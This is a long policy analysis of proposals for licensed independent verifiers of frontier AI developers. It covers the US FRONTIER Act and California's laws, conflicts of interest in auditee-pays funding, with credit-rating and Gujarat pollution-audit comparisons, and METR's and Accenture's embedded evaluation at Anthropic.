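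The immunity goes further than this argument requires. The exception covers only physical injury, so a hospital group that lost $2 billion in an AI cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately helped the developer hide the danger. A limit on damages, or compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount, would protect small verifiers and still give them a financial reason to be careful. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in their reports but sets no fine, so the main sanction would be losing the licence.

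The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection. People harmed by a model could still sue the company that built it, and the IVO's report might help them show that the company had ignored a warning. Earlier proposals, including Ball's, would have given developers legal protection in return for accepting private oversight.

The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, followed the earlier approach. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose model was certified could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Opponents feared that people hurt by AI would lose their claims because a private body, paid by the developer, had made a mistake. Legislators removed this defence, and the version that became law in 2026 does not change liability rules.

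Removing the legal shield made the bill easier to defend, but it also removed the strongest incentive for developers to take part. A voluntary certificate that doesn't protect developers in court has to attract them through reputation, insurance or customers' demands. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory, so it doesn't need to offer developers an incentive.

### The June draft and the bill's prospects

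In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have made CAISI's director the licensing authority and required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to use an IVO, whatever it spent on AI. The same IVO would have both checked compliance and judged adequacy.

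Under the June draft, an IVO would also have lost its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe, even if the developer had ignored its warnings. Developers would have had to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, whether or not officials had licensed any by then. The July bill corrects both faults, but in doing so it allows the start of compulsory assessment to be delayed indefinitely.

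According to King, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029. The July bill moved licensing to the new Under Secretary and left that money out. King still wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, so that government and industry have trusted measurement methods, but he would keep it out of licensing and enforcement. This matters for the recruitment argument because even a strong supporter of private verifiers thinks the government still needs its own experts.

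The draft's biggest political problem was pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state rules, and critics viewed it more favourably. King reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the new version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

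Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and Fathom lists the company with OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those coming to support independent verification. Their support makes legislation more likely to pass, but it is weak evidence that the design is good, because a developer that expects oversight would probably rather choose its own verifier than receive a government inspector.

By December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, was rewriting it and might proceed without the other, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of companies' use of AI to build new AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which strengthens her position. The present bill lapses when the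 new Congress begins in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's two laws

California has moved faster than Congress on frontier AI. Its 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that give private organisations a role in the checking too.

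SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets California certify IVOs to assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. Certification is voluntary, and developers don't have to hire a certified organisation. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a compulsory register for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Clients can use the register to see who an auditor is and which rules it has accepted, but registration is much weaker evidence that the auditor can judge a frontier model.

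Within weeks, Newsom decided this was too slow. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) described the new IVOs as bodies with "sufficient technical expertise" to review models objectively. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the auditor register. It is not yet clear how strictly California will define expertise.

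The order also set up a group of outside experts to advise on stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists four members: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Hadfield. The group's report came out on time, on 16 November.

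The report's proposals would bring California's voluntary scheme closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea. The state would set baseline standards for major developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also suggests that officials might assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose.

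One proposal is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to give more people access to AI computing. Verifiers might one day use CalCompute for some of their work, though not for testing closed models. In the meantime, the surcharge would make audits more expensive.

These recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Saxena reported on 26 November in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, which leaves little time to settle who should pay verifiers, who should choose them and how much they need to know.

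### Illinois and other states

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, but it has no designation system like California's and barely specifies what qualifies someone to carry out the audits. A developer could meet the requirement by hiring a firm that is good at checking documents but has never tested a frontier model. Such a firm might be able to audit compliance, but it would be poorly equipped to judge whether the developer's plan was adequate.

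Connecticut is piloting the IVO model, Virginia is studying it, and Ohio legislators are considering a bill. Small trials could produce the missing evidence on cost, staffing and quality, provided some frontier developers take part.

The measures differ most in whether they require developers to hire a verifier and in what they offer the verifier in return.

| Measure | Who must be audited | Who licenses verifiers | What the verifier gains |
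|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Developers with over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in 36 months | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Compulsory clients, a right of access, near-immunity from lawsuits |
| Federal discussion draft (June 2026) | Frontier developers with over $500m revenue in the previous year | Director of CAISI | Compulsory clients, a right of access |
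| California SB 813, first version (2025) | Nobody | State attorney general | Power to issue certificates that protect clients in court |
| California SB 813, as signed | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Official recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Nobody; the state keeps a register | A public listing |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Major frontier developers | The state | Compulsory clients, access to models |
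| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Compulsory clients |

The federal FRONTIER Act could undo some of these state measures. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits and verification of how they handle catastrophic risk. SB 813 would probably survive because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything, but the compulsory system that California's report recommends would not. Illinois's position is less clear, since lawyers could argue about whether a duty already in state law counts as new.

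Trahan's revised version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California could then keep a tougher system, but verifiers might need both federal and state licences, and developers might have to pay for two assessments by people from the same small pool of experts.

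## Whether a verifier can stay independent of the companies it audits

A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would depend on fees from the developers it assesses, and each developer would choose its own verifier. According to AI Frontiers, most current proposals share this auditee-pays model. It is also normal in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

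Letting developers hire their own verifiers is riskier when verifiers match laboratory pay. If a developer finds a report too harsh, it can hire a more lenient verifier, and the one it drops may have to dismiss experts it recruited at great expense.

Some evaluators already seem cautious. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some of them admitted that they watch what they say in case a company refuses to have them back. Her account is second-hand and she did not name the evaluators, but it suggests they fear losing access as well as contracts.

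### Three verifiers and four clients

Suppose the law requires four developers to hire verifiers, and each pays $16 million a year for two reports. Three verifiers have licences. Verifier A has two clients and 30 experts, while B and C have one client and 15 experts each. Each expert costs $1 million a year, so all three verifiers spend nearly everything they earn.

One of A's clients wants to release a model with safeguards that A considers inadequate. If A reports this, the client has perhaps a 50% chance of moving to B or C. Losing the client for three years would cost A $48 million in fees, so reporting the problem has an expected cost of $24 million.

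If A approves the safeguards, it keeps the client but could lose its licence if the model later causes a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of that is 1 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over three years, and that losing the licence would also cost three years' income. A's expected loss is then 3 per cent of $96 million, or about $2.9 million. The last column of the table shows the same choice for a firm with 100 clients.

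| | A (two clients) | B or C (one client) | Firm with 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $32m | $16m | $1.6bn |
| Expected loss from being strict with one client | $24m | $24m | $24m |
| Expected loss from being lenient | $2.9m | $1.4m | $144m |
| Chance of losing the licence above which strictness is cheaper | 25% | 50% | 0.5% |

A verifier with 100 clients would risk far too much by being lenient with one of them, because it could lose its licence and with it all 100 clients. Verifiers B and C have only one client each, so losing the licence would be no worse for them than losing that client.

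The size of the fee doesn't affect the last row, because halving every fee would halve both losses. High pay weakens independence in a different way, because a verifier with a large wage bill runs out of money sooner after a client leaves.

The example leaves out conscience, which matters in a field where many people have accepted lower pay because they worry about AI. It also leaves out the other clients, who might avoid a verifier known for being strict.

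### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, three credit rating agencies dominated their market. Much of their work on mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans, came from a few large banks that could take their business elsewhere. Scholl argues that the agencies had no good commercial reason to be stricter. A strict agency would have lost market share immediately, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten an agency's survival.

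Two studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues suggest that business incentives, not just a lack of skill, made credit ratings less reliable. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. If AI verifiers faced similar incentives, hiring better experts would not be enough to make their reports reliable.

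Credit rating is a close comparison for AI auditing because both markets have few checkers and a few very large clients. An AI developer would find it harder to shop around, since a new verifier would need months to learn how the company worked. But defaults eventually exposed the bad credit ratings, whereas a poor AI audit might never be discovered.

Customers might not punish a lax verifier either. Scholl notes that people buying a building usually want strict fire codes, because they don't want it to burn down. But some AI customers might prefer a developer with an undemanding verifier, taking this as a sign that the developer focuses on the features they want. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had never bought the product.

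### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment with factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on how to fix the problem. In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the regulator.

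By the time Duflo and colleagues began their study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. A full set of samples would usually have cost more, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed the system over two years:

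- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

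The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated some of the readings at these plants too, so they could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as compliant, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

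The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving penalties such as cutting off electricity mainly for the worst offenders. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant.

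The study tested the changes as a package, so it could not measure what each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped.

An AI regulator could copy the arrangement, but it would work somewhat differently. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, so a plant was unlikely to get the same one repeatedly. With three verifiers and four developers, random assignment would soon send a verifier back to a company it had already audited. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would in AI, but the verifier and the developer would then form a closer relationship.

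Pollution readings are also much easier to re-check than judgements about safety. The engineers measured the same chimneys and drains as the auditors, using the same methods. Two competent teams auditing an AI company could examine the same safeguards and disagree about whether they were adequate, so a disagreement would be weak evidence that either team had been dishonest. Re-checking would work better for compliance audits, where an official can establish whether a test took place before release, and for capability tests that another team can repeat.

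Re-checks would need more of the same scarce experts. In the example with four clients, fully repeating one in five reports would cost about $12.8 million a year. With so few clients, though, a licensing office could look at some part of every report, whereas Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

### Whether the threat of losing a licence works

Advocates of IVOs accept that payment by developers creates a conflict of interest. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His answer is that a verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the outcomes set by government.

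Scholl doubts that this would be much of a threat. He cites the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of just $745,000. He also says that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few are left. Arthur Andersen did lose its customers after the collapse of Enron, which it had audited, but the prospect of such ruin had not prevented the failure at Enron.

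A government with only three AI verifiers would be even more reluctant to close one. If it revoked A's licence, two of the four developers would have no verifier, and B and C together would have only 30 experts to assess all four. A's staff could move to B and C, which would solve the capacity problem but keep the people who did the bad audits in the same business.

The Gujarat auditors could already lose their certification for false reports. They also had to renew it every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not stop the auditors from falsifying readings, because hardly anyone checked their work.

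Timing is also a problem when the harm is rare. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a disaster could involve a model several generations newer than the one in the disputed report. The people who signed the report may have left by then. Officials would have to decide whether the verifier had missed something it should have found, and it would be easier to argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

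The FRONTIER Act would also let a licensing office revoke a licence without waiting for a disaster, if a verifier departs seriously from its approved plan or loses its independence. Kalkar and colleagues want regular quality reviews covering a random sample of assessments, those with the highest stakes, and any that attract credible complaints. A verifier would get a deadline to correct minor faults, but serious or repeated ones would stop it from taking new work and put its licence under review.

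Suppose officials review one report in five and have an even chance of spotting an unjustified approval in a report they review. A verifier that approved the same inadequate safeguards in six reports over three years would have a 47 per cent chance of getting caught. If it lost its licence when caught, strictness would be cheaper than leniency for A, for which a 25 per cent risk is enough, and almost as cheap as leniency for B and C. Revocation can therefore deter a verifier even in a very small market, but only if officials examine its work often and can recognise a bad report.

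### Paying verifiers from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose to stop developers from choosing their verifiers or paying them directly. The law would require developers to pay into a pooled fund in advance, with larger fees for companies that needed more assessment. A fund administrator, with no verifiers or developers on its governing body, would choose the verifier for each job.

Verifiers would submit plans for the work, and a committee would judge each verifier's expertise, staffing and security before comparing prices. A developer could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages for completed work, whatever the findings. It would also keep money in reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto.

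Under this system, A could criticise a client's safeguards without putting $16 million a year at risk. It could still pay its experts as much as a laboratory does, because the conflict of interest comes from the developer's control over the fee, not its size. High pay could even help, because well-paid auditors have more to lose if they are caught cheating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

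Anthropic said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC, although it is paying Accenture directly for now. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool the funding.

Such a fund has few good precedents. Kalkar and colleagues point to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects compulsory fees from companies. But it uses the money to oversee auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, began with $130 million over six years but depends on Meta for further money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer model because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay, though it does this case by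 case and not through a fund. The Gujarat trial paid auditors centrally, but the researchers raised the money, so the trial did not test whether an administrator could collect it from the plants.

A fund for frontier AI would have very few contributors. If four developers paid equal shares, a dispute with one could hold up a quarter of the fund's income, so it would need a large reserve. Developers would also have strong reason to lobby the administrator or the legislators who set the fees. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan, including the administrator, either do not exist or have no authority to do this work.

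Advocates expect competition to make verifiers improve their methods, and Scholl argues that random assignment would remove that incentive. This is true of a pure lottery, but the Gujarat scheme assigned auditors at random and still rewarded accuracy, and Kalkar and colleagues would give weight to past quality reviews when choosing verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the administrator, which would be an improvement only if the administrator could tell good work from bad.

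### Relying on donations

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models, and it told CNBC that OpenAI did not pay for its review of the Hugging Face attack. In her fundraising appeal, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from laboratory employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

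A developer therefore cannot cut METR's income by refusing to work with it. But donors could also have influence, since they may have strong views on AI or own shares in AI companies. They may also lose interest, and their gifts don't automatically grow when there are more models to assess. The three verifiers in the example would together spend over $60 million a year on staff. METR's recent $71 million in commitments, an exceptional fundraising success, would cover little more than one year of that.

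The evaluator Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), because it wants the field to become an established industry where evaluators are properly paid. It refuses any payment that depends on its findings, and accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent a client from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still want the client's next contract.

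A verifier funded by donations still depends on developers for access. Developers can stop inviting METR back, and their staff may be afraid to speak to it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. A legal right to interview staff, with protection for those who speak, would help more than a change in funding.

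### Restrictions on other services and shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Otherwise a verifier could help a developer design its safeguards and then have to judge its own work. It might also overlook a fault to protect a consulting contract worth more than the audit. The restriction matters most for large firms with many lines of business, such as Accenture, which already has commercial ties to Anthropic.

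A ban on selling other services would still leave a verifier earning audit fees from the developers it audits. If the ban covered all consulting, not just work for those developers, it could make the verifier less independent by removing income that would help it survive losing a client. Compulsory rotation of auditors would more directly limit a verifier's relationship with a developer. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported rotation in 2002, Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. With only three AI verifiers, however, a developer could wait for the most lenient one's turn.

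Auditors have a conflict of interest if they own shares in a company they audit. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Apollo Research applies a similar rule to anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. Brundage and colleagues propose a less strict rule that would let shareholders do limited technical work.

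If auditors were barred only from owning shares in the company they audit, some conflicts of interest would remain, because an auditor with shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. But a ban on shares in any frontier developer would exclude many people with recent experience of building these models, unless they could sell their shares. Private verifiers would then have much the same trouble recruiting as a government agency.

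### When auditors and developers hire the same people

Because evaluators and laboratories compete for the same researchers, some auditors will hope to work at a laboratory later. An auditor who wants a job at OpenAI in two years may hesitate to embarrass its managers now. Or she might decide that the best way to get the job is to find a dangerous flaw everyone else has missed, particularly if the company's safety researchers do the hiring. It is not clear which incentive would be stronger.

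Higher pay would make auditors less tempted to leave for a laboratory. An expert on METR's midpoint salary of $394,500 could gain about $600,000 a year by moving to a laboratory job worth $1 million. If the verifier also paid $1 million, she would have much less reason to please a future employer. This is a good reason for verifiers to match laboratory pay, even if they could recruit enough people for less.

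A cooling-off period would prevent auditors from joining a developer soon after assessing it, but it could be expensive. Suppose a verifier promised each expert $1 million to cover a year's wait after leaving. If experts stayed for three years on average, this would add about $333,000 per expert to annual costs, or $10 million a year for a team of 30. A narrower ban would cover only the developers an expert had assessed. Someone who had audited both of A's clients could then move straight to either of the other two companies, so the verifier might not need to compensate her.

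Waiting periods can also stop former laboratory staff from auditing their old employer for a year, but this has the same drawback as the federal impartiality rule.

Views that auditors share with company staff are harder to regulate than job offers. Many evaluators and safety researchers at AI labs belong to the same small field and may have been colleagues or friends for years. They may trust one another's explanations too readily, or share assumptions about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify than financial ones, and want more research on how to deal with them.

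Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this view, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about a day at each plant per visit, whereas an AI verifier could work alongside a developer's staff for months and come to see the company's problems as they do.

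Using several groups of evaluators might help. The researchers and evaluators who signed the letter described by Jefferson Public Radio want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety employees have. A second group would be most useful if its members came from a different background, such as aviation safety or bank supervision, and did not expect to work for an AI company. They would still need colleagues who understood frontier models, and a government agency would have to recruit those colleagues from the same small field.

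## Evaluators working inside the companies

Six METR employees have been working inside Anthropic since about mid-October 2026, with company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within a developer with access close to an employee's. No law required Anthropic to let them in. Nobody licenses them, and the developer chooses them, but they are the closest thing so far to a test of whether private bodies can supply the people, access and candour that an audit needs.

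### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement on 12 September in an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

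Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the contract talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The two people were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen an existing contract that let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

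Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant clause as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a developer could presumably keep this pledge by paying someone to test a model, without letting anyone check how the company itself behaves.

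### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. It wants evaluators to understand frontier models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. According to the French technology site Clubic, new evaluators start with less access and less freedom to publish until they show they can keep secrets and do the work.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
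|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve it |
| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own assessment of the dangers of its models. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator is weak evidence for outsiders, because they can't tell whether Anthropic would have let the evaluator publish a harsh one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review is finished.

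NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. There are good reasons for each restriction, but each could hide something important. Customer data would help an auditor judge how people misuse a model. If a company investigates an incident through its lawyers, some of the records may become privileged. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make its working notes less useful to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for its competitors could leak its designs. It says it will generally try to share architectural details that are important enough to the assessment, after an internal review.

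### METR's terms

Anthropic has given the six METR employees office space and internal tools, and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's published views on its risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Readers would then know that METR considered the missing evidence important, but they couldn't judge it themselves.

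In return, METR's team has signed confidentiality agreements and works separately from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. METR had already set up six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The negotiators also discussed tougher precautions. One was to have laboratory employees watch the embedded teams at work, which would make frank interviews with staff difficult. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at a second one at the same time. If that rule applied to individuals, five laboratories with six evaluators each would need 30 different people, more than half of METR's staff. It would also prevent the same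 expert from comparing how two companies handle the same risk.

### Accenture's terms

Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Under the agreement of 18 September, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Four weeks later, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights.

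Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, about 13 times the estimated annual cost of a team of 30 experts paid $1 million each. This is the best evidence so far that a private body could afford pay that competes with the labs'. But the investment is only an expectation, and "building capacity" could include software, training and computing as well as salaries. Half the money would also come from Anthropic, which Accenture is evaluating and which is paying Accenture directly for now.

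On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and an evaluator should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business because it already has commercial ties to Anthropic. The direct payment doesn't in itself break the condition about findings, since a fixed fee doesn't depend on what the evaluator concludes.

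METR meets these conditions more easily, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, which addresses concerns about financial dependence but not about shared friendships and opinions. METR's writing about Anthropic is a better test of whether those ties make it lenient.

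### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR publicly criticised Anthropic before it had employee-like access to the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI systems doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on how Anthropic's staff used its models, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year, so at least one developer has kept working with an evaluator that criticised it.

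METR then investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

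The researchers used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it stressed that both figures were very uncertain.

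Access to unpublished data improved this work in two ways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Seeing the computing data probably helped more, because it let METR say with confidence that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Someone who saw only the public models could hardly have ruled that out.

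However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible safety reason for secrecy, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same.

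McCandlish added that this study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The narrower redaction rules announced in October therefore remain largely untested. If the agreed categories cover most details of how Anthropic trains its models, a report under the new rules might have just as many gaps.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, was blunter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed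 to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

It is harder to show that METR's findings changed a decision. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy, along with new safety and security measures, but he didn't attribute the measures to METR. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report under the embedded team's name, though the list leaves out some of METR's work. The team had then been inside Anthropic for less than six weeks, about half as long as the earlier study took.

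### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI may have made its employees less willing to do so when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

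Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. He also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. In an open letter, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

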